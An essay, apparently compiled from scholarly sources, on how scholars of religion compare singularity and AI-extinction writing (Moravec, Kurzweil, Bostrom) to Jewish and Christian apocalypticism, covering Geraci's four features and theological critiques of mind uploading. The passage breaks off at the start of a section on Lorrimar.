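# Scholars of religion on "apocalyptic AI", from 2010 to 2026

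## What scholars of religion mean by apocalypse

For nearly twenty years, scholars of religion have argued that secular predictions about artificial intelligence (AI) repeat a religious pattern. The pattern comes from ancient Jewish and Christian writings in which a corrupt world will soon end and a perfect one will replace it. Robert Geraci set out the argument at length in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), a book about engineers and inventors who expected people to live for ever in machines. More recently, scholars have extended the comparison to people who warn that AI may kill everyone. In *Prophetic memory*, Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh (2026) argue that both hopeful and fearful speakers place themselves, "consciously or not", in the line of the biblical prophets, although none of them claims to.

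The word "apocalypse" comes from the Greek for revelation, or unveiling. Scholars of the ancient texts use it to mean a piece of writing, while in everyday English it means the end of the world, or a catastrophe on a similar scale. CenSAMM's *Apocalypticism* (2021), a dictionary entry from the Centre for the Critical Study of Apocalyptic and Millenarian Movements in Bedford, England, traces the everyday sense back to 1894, when John Swinton wrote of "prophecies of approaching apocalypse". By 1940 an American magazine could use the word for the war in Europe.

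### An example: 4 Ezra

A Jewish author wrote 4 Ezra near the end of the first century CE, decades after a Roman army destroyed Jerusalem and its temple. (Some English Bibles include it as part of 2 Esdras.) The author set the story centuries earlier, after the Babylonians destroyed the city, and made Ezra, a revered figure from Israel's past, the main character.

In *2 Esdras 3*, Ezra lies troubled on his bed in Babylon, in the thirtieth year after the fall of Jerusalem. He thinks of the ruined city and the wealth around him, and he complains to God, asking, "Are the deeds of Babylon better than those of Zion?" He admits that his people have sinned, but says that every other nation has too, and the others prosper.

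In *2 Esdras 7*, an angel answers Ezra by telling him what is going to happen. A city that is now invisible will appear. The Messiah will come, and those who have survived the troubles before his coming will rejoice for four hundred years. Then the Messiah and every other human being will die, and for seven days the world will return to the silence that came before creation. After that the world will wake, the earth will give up its dead, and God will judge them, with a furnace on one side and a paradise on the other. The angel says that God made "not one world but two", and he describes the day of judgement as "the end of this age and the beginning of the immortal age to come".

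In 4 Ezra, Ezra says that the world to come will bring delight to few people and torment to many. Readers familiar with the modern debate about AI will notice that the book also includes human extinction, which lasts a week. For the book's first readers, who had lost their city and their temple, the important part was what came afterwards.

### Apocalypse, eschatology, apocalypticism

The standard definition of the genre comes largely from the biblical scholar John J. Collins. In the 1970s he led a group that surveyed texts from roughly 250 BCE to 250 CE that scholars had called apocalyptic. Most were Jewish or Christian, and some were Greek, Roman or Persian. The group listed recurring features, such as visions, journeys through heaven, persecutions, reviews of history and instructions to hide the book. No text had every feature, but a few features appeared in all of them, and Collins (1979)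 based the definition in *Apocalypse* on those. An apocalypse is "a genre of revelatory literature with a narrative framework", in which a being from another world passes a revelation to a human. The revelation concerns both time, because it promises salvation at the end, and space, because it discloses a supernatural world that already exists. Other scholars wanted the definition to include the purpose of such writing. In the amended version that Just (2001) sets out, an apocalypse is also meant to interpret its readers' present circumstances and influence their behavior.

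Salvation matters more in this definition than destruction. Some of the texts that Collins classified have no cosmic upheaval and deal only with what happens to individual souls, but nearly all of them promise a personal life after death. Whether the saved rise to heaven or live on a renewed earth, they enter an existence in which "all the constraints of the human condition, including death, are transcended". Collins has held this view since. First Things' *Apocalypse and Eschatology* quotes him as finding the common element in a judgement "beyond the bounds of history", which is different from an imminent end of the world. Cornwall's (2026) review of Collins's newest book, *Apocalypticism as a Worldview in Ancient Judaism*, reports the same view, that the end is always "a prelude to a new creation or new life".

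"Apocalypse" differs in meaning from two related terms, eschatology and apocalypticism. Eschatology is any account of the final fate of persons, of humanity or of the world. On a broad definition, a physicist's account of the death of the sun is eschatology, but it is not apocalyptic. Apocalypticism is the conviction that the present world is corrupt and will soon be overthrown and replaced. People can hold that conviction without writing an apocalypse. Collins's encyclopedia article *Apocalypse* (2005) gives the example of the Community Rule, one of the Dead Sea Scrolls, which divides the world between forces of light and darkness and says that God will end wickedness at a final judgement. It presents this as plain doctrine, without a vision or an angel.

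The debate about AI concerns the apocalyptic outlook. No one claims that an engineer's forecast is an apocalypse in the strict sense, since no heavenly messenger dictates it. Scholars disagree about how far the outlook can move from its religious setting and still count as apocalyptic. In his encyclopedia article, Collins allows that secular survivalists who expect a cosmic disaster and a new world order are apocalyptic "in an attenuated sense", and he treats the likeness as a matter of degree. In *The Genre Apocalypse Reconsidered* (2016), he grants that even the ancient genre has "fuzzy edges".

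In *Secular Apocalyptic Thought*, Jones (2022) bases his account on four beliefs from the book of Revelation: the present order is corrupt, a crisis is coming, a divine force guides the crisis, and a lasting utopia follows. In the secular version, natural or human forces guide the crisis, and the other three beliefs are unchanged. CenSAMM's working definition is much broader. It covers any belief in the "impending or possible destruction of the world itself", a global physical catastrophe, or the radical transformation of society, and it includes secular cases.

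A catastrophe is enough to meet the dictionary definition, while Collins and Jones both require a better world to follow it. Authors do not always notice which version they are using. Lagerkvist and colleagues present a passage as Collins's definition, but the wording comes from CenSAMM's summary of him. That summary says an apocalypse "can look to" salvation, whereas Collins's own definition says it must.

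### The writers whom the scholars study

Geraci studied popular science writers, above all Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil. Moravec is a roboticist who wrote *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999). Kurzweil is an inventor, later an engineer at Google, whose books include *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). They argue, roughly, that computer hardware improves exponentially, doubling in power at fairly regular intervals. If that continues, they say, machines will match human intelligence and soon surpass it, and people will be able to keep up only by merging with the machines.

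The singularity is the turning point in this story, the predicted moment when machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. Kurzweil made the word famous, but the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had raised the idea in 1958, and the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge wrote an essay on it in 1993.

Mind uploading, the most ambitious way of joining with the machines, would copy a person's mind into a computer so that the person lives on after the body dies. It assumes that a mind is a pattern that could run on other hardware, as a program can, and that the person survives if the pattern does. Moravec and Kurzweil also expect such minds to spread out from Earth until they fill the cosmos, which Moravec calls a "Mind Fire" and Kurzweil describes as the universe "waking up". Geraci found four features of Jewish and Christian apocalypticism in their books.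 A reader of Collins would take an interest even without Geraci's list, because the story ends with death abolished.

The people who warn of extinction start from much the same premise but expect it to go badly. Their central term is superintelligence, a machine intellect far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the worry its best-known statement in *Superintelligence* (2014). A machine about as able as a human engineer could improve its own design, and each improved version could do the same job better, a process the statistician I. J. Good had called an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s. Bostrom illustrates the danger of giving such a machine a slightly wrong goal with an example that Thelot (2026) retells in *The AI Apocalypse*. A system told only to make paperclips might use up everything on Earth, including people, to make them. It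 would need no malice, only to be better than people at achieving its goals, which the argument assumes it is.

Writers in this group use "existential risk" to mean a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. The term therefore includes some futures in which people survive, such as a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow.

Such warnings reached a wide public in the spring of 2023. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written about the danger for many years, told readers of *Time* that if development went ahead "everyone will die". Geoffrey Hinton, who went on to share the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, said he had suddenly changed his mind about how soon machines would surpass people, and asked, "How do we survive that?" In May, AI researchers and company heads, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, signed a one-sentence public statement. It asked governments and the public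 to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as "a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement didn't specify when or how extinction would happen, which probably made it easier for people who disagreed on both to sign it.

The line between the hopeful and the fearful is not firm because, as Lagerkvist and colleagues point out, the same person can be both. About a year before signing, Altman had written that AI and other technologies would let people cure all diseases and colonise space. The same scholars call optimists of Kurzweil's kind "aberrations" today, which seems too strong when their own examples include his 2024 book and a recent essay by the investor Marc Andreessen arguing that AI will save the world. Optimists still publish, but the fearful now attract more attention, including from scholars.

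### Describing and judging

Most of the scholars in this debate work in religious studies, and some are theologians. The two disciplines often read the same books. Scholars in religious studies describe, compare and try to explain what people believe and do, without judging whether the beliefs are true. Theologians may also describe, compare and explain, but they reason from within a tradition and can therefore make judgements on its behalf.

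Mind uploading shows how scholars of religion differ from theologians. A scholar of religion can observe that uploading and resurrection both promise a new kind of body and an end to death, and can ask how each promise affects the people who accept it. A Christian theologian can add that a copy in a computer is not what Christians hope for, and that they should not settle for it. Scholars of religion also criticise. Lagerkvist and colleagues want the AI industry's spokesmen to reflect on what they are doing, and close by attacking the industry's power. Their objections are political, and a reader can accept them without sharing a creed.

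Comparing texts in this way also doesn't imply that they are historically related or that the beliefs in them are foolish. Collins, who put texts from different cultures into one genre, wrote that "Similarity does not necessarily imply historical relationships." The centre in Bedford that publishes the dictionary was set up with money from the Panacea Society, a small religious community whose members believed that the Garden of Eden had stood in that town and waited there for Jesus to return. The last of them died in 2012, and the charitable trust that inherited the Society's money founded the centre, which held a conference on AI and the apocalypse in the Society's old garden in 2018. A historian who calls the Panaceans apocalyptic is reporting what they expected without judging whether they were right to expect it, and the same is true of a scholar who applies the term to Kurzweil or Yudkowsky.

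The word is harder to keep neutral outside the discipline. Jones warns that calling a view apocalyptic can make it look "bizarre and irrational" even when the scholar doesn't intend this, so he thinks it irresponsible to use the label loosely. His concern is reasonable, since Thelot compares today's warnings with older prophecies of the end and concludes directly from the similarity that the warnings are "of less concern in the making of policy".

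Scholars of religion use "apocalyptic" to describe a movement without passing judgment on it. Historians regularly call early Christianity an apocalyptic movement, and many of them are Christians.

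## Geraci's argument about robotics and singularity writers

Geraci also uses the word "apocalyptic" descriptively when he applies it to Moravec and Kurzweil. As a doctoral student in religious studies, he wanted to write about religion, science and art, and he chose robotics as the science partly because he thought it would be fun to learn about. In *Robert Geraci*, an interview on TheoFantastique, a website about myth and popular culture, he recalls that even a "cursory look" at popular science on robots and AI "revealed clear religious systems".

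The argument first appeared in Geraci's journal article *Apocalyptic AI* (2008). Geraci's book of the same name (2010) developed it and added interviews with roboticists and fieldwork in the virtual world Second Life. A second article, Geraci's *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), restated the argument and traced the ideas in magazines, novels and government reports. "Apocalyptic AI" refers to a set of books and their promises, not to AI research in general. Berliner Gazette's *artificial revelations between enchantment and enhancement* quotes Geraci's definition of it as "a movement in popular science books" that combines Jewish and Christian apocalyptic categories with predictions based on current technology.

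The abstract of the 2008 article lists three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: alienation within the world, desire for a heavenly new world, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. The book adds a fourth, listed first: a dualistic view of the world, which divides things into two opposed kinds. This addition makes the features depend on one another. People who see the world as divided feel trapped on the wrong side of it. Only a new world without the division could free them, and they couldn't enter it in their present bodies, which belong to the old one. This is a stricter test than a list of resemblances, because many hopeful books promise long life or a better society, but few base the promise on a complaint about how the whole present world is made.

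Geraci's ancient examples include 4 Ezra, 2 Baruch, 1 Enoch, the letters of Paul and the book of Revelation. 2 Baruch is a Jewish apocalypse from about the same time as 4 Ezra, and it is also set around the Babylonian destruction of Jerusalem. 1 Enoch is an older collection of Jewish writings under the name of an ancestor of Noah. Paul's letters and Revelation are Christian. The letters are not apocalypses in Collins's sense, but they share the outlook. In all of these texts, as Geraci reads them, God will soon defeat the evil powers that make good people suffer and will set up a kingdom without evil.

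### A divided world

The ancient division is between good and evil powers, which fight each other, and also between two ages. Evil prevails in the present age but will have no power in the next. The angel in 4 Ezra means these two ages when he tells Ezra that God made two worlds.

Geraci argues that Moravec and Kurzweil treat the mind as good and the body as bad. Ali (2019), in *"White Crisis" and/as "Existential Risk"*, faults Geraci for neglecting race but accepts this part of the analysis and lists the opposed pairs, with the good term first: knowledge and ignorance, machine and biology, mind and body, virtual and physical.

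Authors who don't believe in souls can still be dualists. The title of an essay by Moravec (1986), *Dualism Through Reductionism*, describes how he reached this position. He started from reductionism, the view that a mind is nothing more than a physical process in a brain, and concluded that a person is a pattern and need not stay in a brain. This idea, which underlies uploading, is dualist because it lets the self leave its body. Moravec told readers that they could treat his proposals as thought experiments, but that he thought of them as "real, highly desirable, possibilities for the foreseeable future".

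Giulio Prisco, whose essays the book discusses, is a transhumanist, someone who wants technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, suffering and death. In *Book Review*, Prisco (2010) liked the book "very, very much" but found its emphasis on dualism excessive. He wrote that transhumanists don't hate their bodies, but regard bodies and brains as good machines and expect to build better ones. His objection works against the harsher version of the claim, in which flesh is contemptible. It works less well against the claim itself, because he also hoped for "much better physical supports for our minds", which assumes that the mind is separate from the body and matters more.

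### Alienation

Ezra complains that his people suffer while worse people prosper. In 2 Baruch, Jeremiah's secretary Baruch also mourns the ruined Jerusalem and says that those who were never born are better off.

Geraci's main modern example comes from *Mind Children*, where Moravec calls the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst aspect of personal death. A lifetime of learning disappears, and the next person has to start again. As Geraci summarises the view, life before death is unsatisfactory too, because people learn slowly, forget quickly and have only a few decades to think.

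Moravec also gave the complaint a history in his essay *The Universal Robot*. He argued that human minds evolved to hold the skills and memories of "a stone-age life", and that the world has been getting too complicated for them for the last ten thousand years. People have kept up by dividing their labour, using poetry as an aid to memory, writing things down and, recently, building machines that do some of the thinking. On Moravec's account, people are even less suited to space. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec (1992) calls "earth-adapted biological humans" ill-equipped to explore and colonise the universe, and points out that machines have already gone farther.

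Geraci says that these limits cause "despair" among the writers, but that is a strong word for such cheerful books, and the passages he relies on show impatience more often than anguish. The complaints also have different targets. Ezra's people had conquerors, and Revelation attacks Rome under the name of Babylon, but Moravec accuses nobody. His complaint is about the human brain, so it applies to the most fortunate people as much as to anyone else. The comparison holds only in that both the ancient and the modern writers conclude that nothing inside the present order can fix the problem.

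### A transcendent new world

The ancient authors hoped for a new world rather than a repaired one. At the end of Revelation, the first heaven and the first earth have passed away, a new Jerusalem comes down from God, and there is no more death. In one of the visions in 1 Enoch, a new heaven also replaces the old one.

The counterpart in the robotics books is cyberspace, which there means a world that exists only as computation. In the story, uploaded minds move there gradually, living first in robot bodies and later without any physical body. They and the machines then spread out from Earth and turn the matter they find into computers.

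*Pigs in Cyberspace* gives Moravec's reasons for expecting the last step. Robots at the edge of the settled region would find raw territory to develop, but as the region grew, the edge would become an ever smaller fraction of it. Robots in the interior would have to compete by making better use of the matter they already had. Moravec compares this with miniaturization, in which engineers fit more into the same space. Eventually the interior would do little except compute. In *Robot*, he says that the expansion will be a "physical affair" but will leave behind "a subtler world, with less action and even more thought". This spreading region of thought is the "Mind Fire".

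Kurzweil predicts much the same future. In *The Singularity Is Near*, intelligence spreads from Earth until the "dumb" matter of the universe has become "exquisitely sublime forms of intelligence", which he describes as the universe waking up.

Geraci's argument depends on these cosmic chapters. The third feature requires a world that ends the division between mind and body. A computer in which a few people live on comfortably would not end it, because the rest of the universe would still be dead matter. If all matter thinks, no dead matter is left to divide from mind. Prisco quotes the book's comment that, if the promises come true, the world will be, "once again, a place of magic".

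### Purified bodies

Paul told the Christians of Corinth that "flesh and blood cannot inherit the Kingdom". Bishop (2021) cites the verse for the comparison in *The Coming Kingdom*, a blog summary of Geraci's first article. Paul expected God to change the perishable body into one that could not die. 2 Baruch likens the transformed righteous to angels and stars. Asked about the ancient hope by a reporter for Broadband Breakfast's *AI Apocalypse?*, Geraci said that to live in God's new world "you have to have a glorious new body".

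In the robotics books, people get their new bodies by uploading their minds. *Uploading by the Moravec Procedure* describes Moravec's best-known method, which is surgery on a patient who stays awake. A robot surgeon, whose hand branches into billions of tiny fingers, exposes the brain and records the activity of its surface cells. A computer builds a simulation that behaves the same way, and the surgeon then removes the cells it has replaced and moves on to the next layer. Once the last layer is gone, the mind is running in the computer. Because the patient is conscious throughout, there is no obvious moment of death.

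The first uploaded people would live in robots. Later they would need robots only for errands in the physical world, because in a virtual environment, as Kurzweil puts it, "a virtual body will do just fine". They would still need some kind of computer to run on, so Geraci writes of purified bodies rather than souls. In an earlier article, which Ali quotes, he called the idea "misembodiment". The future self keeps some sort of housing, "purified, in this case, of its humanness".

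The promise extends to people who have already died. Prisco thinks Moravec may have been the first to make it, in a 1978 essay for the science fiction magazine *Analog*. Moravec wrote that a future machine society should take with it the information in human minds and genes, so that it could reconstitute "a whole human community" if the occasion arose. By the time of *Mind Children*, he had a plan for people who had left no such record. A powerful enough computer would work backwards from surviving traces of the past to rebuild the minds that caused them. The New Atlantis, retelling the journalist Ed Regis's account of the plan, gives Isaac Newton as an example. Kurzweil has said he hopes to bring back his father. He and Moravec both think a replica would be as good as the original, since it would have the same pattern.

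*Pigs in Cyberspace* takes the idea further, arguing that minds this powerful would need only a tiny fraction of their power to replay the whole of human history, and would do so many times. Moravec concluded that the present moment is "almost certainly" one of the replays.

The largest gap in Geraci's comparison is judgement. In 4 Ezra the dead rise so that God can judge them, but Moravec and Kurzweil include no judgement of the dead. Collins treats judgement as central to the ancient outlook, yet it isn't one of Geraci's four features. The nearest thing to it that Geraci reports is Moravec's assurance that "antisocial software would sell poorly" and that manufacturers would soon stop making it.

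### One passage and the four features

A few sentences from Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contain nearly the whole scheme. Bishop quotes them but attributes them to the engineer Kevin Warwick. Kurzweil writes that until now "our mortality was tied to the longevity of our hardware", so people died when the hardware crashed. He predicts that people will "cross the divide" when they move themselves into their computing technology. After that, a person's identity will rest on a "mind file" that continues to develop. "We will be software, not hardware", he says, and staying immortal will depend on making backups often enough.

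The dualism is in the two computing terms, hardware for the body and software for the person, and Kurzweil clearly prefers to be software. The alienation is in the first sentence, where people die because the hardware they depend on, but don't identify with, wears out. The new world is on the other side of "the divide". Kurzweil says least about it here, and someone who hadn't read the rest of the book might think he was describing a medical procedure. The purified body is a succession of computers, since the owner can move the file whenever the computer holding it fails.

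Geraci compares two promises of endless life in a new body, and at that level the comparison holds. But the promises rest on very different grounds. Paul's risen body cannot perish, while Kurzweil's mind file can be lost if the person is careless about maintaining it. The person in this passage is immortal only because copies exist, which agrees with the abstract of Geraci's 2008 article, where immortality comes from "infinite replicability".

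### Two stages of history

Several ancient texts describe a good age on earth between the present troubles and the final end. In 4 Ezra it lasts four hundred years. In Revelation Christ reigns for a thousand years before a new heaven and earth replace the old ones. In 2 Baruch each vine will have a thousand branches during this age, and the resurrection comes after it. Geraci finds a similar order of events in the robotics books, where a technological paradise for biological people comes before the end of biological life.

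In Moravec's first stage, robots do the work and people enjoy a long retirement, living in what he calls in *Robot* a "comfortable tribalism". Geraci likens this stage to the Garden of Eden. The second stage follows because the robots keep improving. In Elon University's *Superhumanism*, Moravec expects robots to become as intelligent as people by 2040 and then to displace them as the dominant form of life. This doesn't worry him, because he regards the robots as a continuation of humanity. He thinks they will no more cause its extinction than a new generation of children causes the extinction of its parents. He adds that robots are much more likely than biological children to resurrect us.

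Kurzweil's first stage is medical. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a book chapter about him, quotes a 2024 talk in which he explained "longevity escape velocity". Each year that people live uses up a year of their remaining life, but medical progress adds some of it back. By 2029, he said, a diligent person will get back a full year for each year that passes, and later more than a year. Someone who reached that point in good health could expect never to die of old age. Geraci notes that the robotics writers generally treat biotechnology as a source of "intermediate gains" that will keep people alive until they can leave their biological bodies for good.

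The two-stage pattern fits Moravec better than Kurzweil, who has people replace themselves gradually, so that they might not notice when the second stage began. The pattern is also weaker evidence than the four features, because technologies arrive one after another and almost any long forecast will have an earlier, milder stage and a later, stranger one. But the robotics books do share with Revelation a first paradise that is only temporary, even though most people would gladly settle for it.

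### Evolution in God's place

Ancient apocalypses assured their readers that God had settled the course of events in advance and that the new world would come however bad things looked. Almost all the writers Geraci studies reject the God of the Bible, so they need something else to guarantee the outcome. He described the substitution to Broadband Breakfast: "we're gonna slide out God and slide in" whichever cosmic law of science the reader prefers.

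In Moravec's books, the law is evolution. *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an article adapted from *Mind Children*, begins with human DNA, which Moravec describes as a tape holding about a billion bits of information. Those bits accumulated over at least three billion years, as many variations failed and the few successful ones were copied. More recently, evolution produced nervous systems that can learn. Moravec calls learning "a faster kind of evolution" because an animal that learns can store new information in the connections between its cells without waiting for a lucky mutation. Intelligent machines could redesign themselves, which would be faster still. On this view, robotics engineers are continuing a process that began with the first living cells.

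Kurzweil treats Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, as one case of a "Law of Accelerating Returns". Under this law, orderly systems, including human culture, have to grow exponentially. A quantity that doubles every year is at about a thousandth of its target ten years before reaching it, so most people who looked at it then would think it had hardly started.

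In June 2008 *IEEE Spectrum*, a magazine for electrical and electronics engineers, published a special report on the singularity. According to Geraci, most of the contributors agreed with Kurzweil that the brain is a computer and that a machine could in principle equal it, but they thought this was centuries away at the earliest. They did not accept that such a machine was guaranteed. Kurzweil replied, as he usually does to people who doubt his dates, that they picture history as a straight line when it is a curve.

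Hugo de Garis, another AI researcher Geraci discusses, thinks that physical law itself may make such machines inevitable. Geraci finds that these writers also consider the transition morally good. Darwin's theory supports neither claim, because natural selection has no destination and favours whatever leaves the most descendants. Moravec concedes that evolution works by "blind chance", but says that it "nevertheless makes progress". A blind process that reliably reaches the right end looks a lot like providence, so Geraci's comparison is persuasive on this point.

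The writers' certainty about the future has limits. Bishop reports a fear among them that people will turn from science to religion, or that wars over the machines will keep humanity out of its virtual kingdom. Neither fear makes much sense if the laws of physics guarantee that future. But believers in an end fixed by God have often campaigned for it too, so the inconsistency doesn't count against comparing the writers to them.

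### What Geraci does not claim

Geraci's argument doesn't require the predictions to be false. In the second 2010 publication, he writes that they matter "whether or not they are plausible" and that many experts find them plausible. In a January 2011 blog post, on the page headed *worst news in robotics...ever* (2011), he explains that his writings "are not generally intended to evaluate the likelihood" of what Kurzweil and Moravec promise. In the same post, though, he more or less sides with a science journalist who found some of the promises exciting and others improbable. In another post, he writes that he refuses to believe that technological choices are predetermined, which amounts to rejecting the guarantee.

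Because of this restraint, a failed forecast doesn't weaken Geraci's argument. Kurzweil said in 2009 that by 2024 technology would be able to return him to a biological age of forty. He turned 76 in 2024, and *Machines of Loving Grace* observes that the plan "doesn't seem to have worked out". The failure is a reason to trust Kurzweil's dates less, but whether his books have the structure of an apocalypse doesn't depend on whether the forecast came true.

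Geraci also thinks the writers are sincere. Kurzweil calls his work a "spiritual quest" and has written that people need a new religion. Geraci complains that commentators overlook the "intellectual honesty" of such writers' spiritual claims. Elsewhere in the same article, he is less generous. He says the writers use themes of salvation to give their books "cultural authority", which sounds like a tactic. He also borrows a phrase from the historian of religions David Chidester and calls this strand of transhumanism an "authentic fake", a fraudulent set of practices that still has real religious effects, such as building communities and giving people a purpose. These remarks don't contradict one another outright, since a writer can believe a claim and also benefit from making it. But Geraci doesn't explain how they fit together, so a reader could come away with either attitude.

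Geraci doesn't use "religion" as an insult. On his blog he calls it a tool that is "not inherently evil", and he says elsewhere that he is agnostic about gods. Some of the people he describes accept the word. Prisco remembers joining a transhumanist mailing list in the late 1990s and thinking he had found a powerful new religion. He kept this to himself because he expected the other members to throw him out.

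Geraci's one claim that goes beyond structure is that the writers' beliefs result from the long influence of Jewish and Christian apocalypticism. He supports it by comparing their beliefs with popular robotics in Japan. The four features could describe the books correctly even if he were wrong about where the beliefs came from.

### Two authors or a movement?

Geraci takes most of his evidence for the four features from two men. His principal texts are Moravec's *Mind Children* and *Robot* and Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and *The Singularity Is Near*. He says that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, Warwick, de Garis and, to a lesser extent, David Levy support them. A sceptic could reply that four books are evidence only of how two authors think, and that Geraci chose these books because they fit the four features.

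The supporting authors don't all agree about uploading, the most important promise. Warwick expects people to become cyborgs, who add computers to their brains and keep their bodies. Levy doesn't say clearly whether people will upload their minds or become cyborgs, although he has expressed some sympathy for Moravec and Kurzweil. Both exceptions, which Geraci himself reports, weaken the fourth feature, since Warwick's kind of cyborg improves the old body instead of exchanging it for a new one. Even Kurzweil doesn't always put copying first. His 2024 sequel, which Mercer reviewed, has the subtitle *When We Merge with AI*.

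Geraci answers the sceptic by pointing to the books' readership. In a survey that robots.net and others advertised, he found that 30 per cent of the robotics enthusiasts surveyed had read at least one book of this kind, with Moravec and Kurzweil by far the most popular authors. Novelists such as Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow have made uploading familiar, though it tends to go wrong in their plots. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality who dislikes the trend, has said that books on the singularity are as common in computer science departments as pictures of the Rapture are in evangelical bookshops.

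This shows that the books have an audience, but not that their readers are followers. Hobbyists who answer a survey about robots are more likely than most people to have read Moravec, and some of them will have read him out of interest in robots. In a passage from the 2010 book that Prisco quotes, Geraci calls popular science authors in robotics and AI the "most influential spokespeople for apocalyptic theology in the Western world". That can't be right, because the *Left Behind* novels, which tell the story of the Christian end times, have sold tens of millions of copies.

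Organisations are better evidence of a movement than readers are. Transhumanist groups have had Kurzweil and Minsky among their directors, and one of them, the Order of Cosmic Engineers, announced its founding at a conference in Second Life in 2008. Its stated purpose included "enabling mind uploading and personality reconstruction", so its members had made the new body and the resurrection of the dead their goals. The Order did not grow quickly, and less than two years later Prisco reported that it had entered a phase of reflection. Geraci describes transhumanism as growing but "still relatively small", and in an article that Ali quotes he is careful not to extend his findings to "all of Euro-American culture".

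Other scholars have read the books similarly. In *A Better Life Through Information Technology?*, DeLashmutt finds an eschatology in Kurzweil, Moravec and the mathematical physicist Frank Tipler, who think information technology might remedy the finitude of human beings and the cosmos. This makes it less likely that Geraci imagined the pattern, but it is weak evidence of the movement's size, because two of DeLashmutt's three authors are the two Geraci discusses.

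Geraci complained on his blog that journalists credit Kurzweil and Vinge but leave out Moravec, even though both based their promises on his work. If Geraci is right, these writers agree largely because they were reading Moravec. Their agreement is then poor evidence that they reached these hopes independently, but it is what one would expect in a movement.

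## Theologians who see a rival account of salvation

Geraci did not address whether the promises in the robotics books are good or whether anyone could keep them. Other scholars accept most of the comparison with religion and try to answer both questions. Most are Christian theologians. Hava Tirosh-Samuelson, a historian of Jewish thought, belongs with them because she also argues from within a tradition. Their traditions already teach something about how death will be overcome, so they treat endless life in a machine as a competing promise.

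### Resurrection and uploading

Noreen Herzfeld, who teaches computer science and theology, began contrasting "cybernetic immortality" with Christian resurrection in 2002, six years before Geraci's first article on Apocalyptic AI. *Religious Transhumanism 15. Lutheran?* (2023), an interview by the Lutheran theologian Ted Peters on the religion website Patheos, gives a compact version of her case. Herzfeld is now a Quaker, but she was brought up Lutheran, and Peters asked her to answer as a Lutheran.

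Her main premise is that a person is a body as well as a mind. She calls the idea behind uploading, that a person is only a pattern, "neo-Cartesian", after René Descartes, the philosopher who separated mind from body. She also compares it to Gnosticism, an ancient religious outlook in which the material world was something to escape. Herzfeld thinks this dualism, which Geraci described, is a mistake.

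Some of Herzfeld's reasons are theological. Christians believe that God took a human body in Jesus, and they meet God through water, bread and wine. Their creed promises the resurrection of the body. Paul treats the risen Jesus as the model for everyone else's resurrection, and in the gospels the risen Jesus eats, drinks and lets Thomas touch his wounds. His body is changed, but it is the same body that died. Herzfeld also insists that Jesus did die. Uploading would continue one part of the self to cheat death, whereas resurrection "does not undo or go around death".

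She concedes that many Christians talk as if a soul merely lives in a body for a while and then leaves for heaven. That belief is much closer to uploading. She contrasts uploading with what the creed teaches, which may not be what many churchgoers expect.

Herzfeld's other reasons don't depend on religious belief. The connections in a brain change constantly, so someone planning to upload has to choose between the young brain and the old one, which has more memories. If the person copies both, she asks, "which one is me?" She also cites the neuropsychologist Antonio Damasio, who found that emotion is essential to making decisions and to much of what we call rational thought. Emotion starts in the body, as when a hiker hears a rustle in the undergrowth and their heart races well before the thinking part of the brain responds.

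The problem of copies is the harder one for Kurzweil and Moravec. Their view that a replica is as good as the original may settle what a copy is worth, but not which of two copies the patient will wake up as. Herzfeld faces a similar problem. If God gives a new body to someone whose old one decayed centuries ago, something has to make it the same person, and the wounds of Jesus, who had been dead only three days, don't show what that would be. Unlike an engineer, though, a believer can leave that question to God.

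She also doubts that the promise is good. She finds something "massively narcissistic" in it, and wonders what resources an immortal mind would take from later generations and whether it would be happy without food, wine or touch.

### A secularist faith

In *Transhumanism as a Secularist Faith*, Tirosh-Samuelson (2012) argues that transhumanism puts old religious hopes into secular terms while giving technology the religious task of saving people. She divides the movement into two strands. One, which she calls straightforwardly secular, focuses on improving people now with drugs, gene therapy and implants. The other, whose mentality she calls apocalyptic, looks forward to immortality in computers. Much of her evidence for the second strand comes from Geraci.

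Tirosh-Samuelson acknowledges that many transhumanists are atheists who see their movement as an extension of secular humanism, and that whether it counts as a religion depends on how one defines religion. But she points out that the movement, like religions, has a hope of transcendence, authoritative texts and leaders, and a belief that history is moving toward a goal. Transhumanists differ mainly in method, using technology where believers use prayer, ritual and moral discipline. She also notes that the biologist Julian Huxley, who coined the word "transhumanism" in 1957, had published *Religion Without Revelation* thirty years earlier.

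Some of these shared features, such as the wish to end poverty and sickness, could equally describe a political party. She concludes that transhumanism functions as a religion "by all measures". Her own division of it into two strands doesn't support so broad a claim, since "secularist faith" describes Kurzweil's books well but not gene therapy.

The 2012 article is mostly descriptive. Her criticism is plainer in Patheos' *Religious Transhumanism 6. Jewish?* (2023), where she says she is giving her own understanding of Judaism and that other Jews might be more open to the transhumanist vision. She starts from the covenant between God and the Jewish people, which presupposes that human beings with bodies will go on existing. In her view, the doctrine of resurrection confirms how much the body matters. She adds that people should imitate God without trying to be God, and that birth, growth,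 ageing and death belong to the dignity of a human life.

From these premises she concludes that transhumanism is "techno-idolatry", because transhumanists expect salvation from things people have made. She also accuses them of planning the obsolescence of the human species. Moravec could accept that description, since the prospect doesn't trouble him.

Tirosh-Samuelson acknowledges that some Jewish writings, including those in the Enoch tradition, describe human beings becoming divine. Geraci uses 1 Enoch as one of his ancient examples. Her premise about the distance between God and humanity is therefore weakest in the part of Judaism that most resembles the robotics books.

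She also rejects uploading for a reason an atheist could share. She says that being "me" requires a body, so a mind in a computer would only be a digital representation of me, and the idea of surviving that way is "conceptually incoherent". Her conclusion follows if the premise is true, but Moravec and Kurzweil deny the premise.

### Lorrimar on minds and bodies

Victoria Lorrimar, a theologian who contributed to the 2018 conference in Bedford, supports that premise with research on embodied cognition. This is the view that thinking depends on the whole body, not just on a brain that receives information from the senses.

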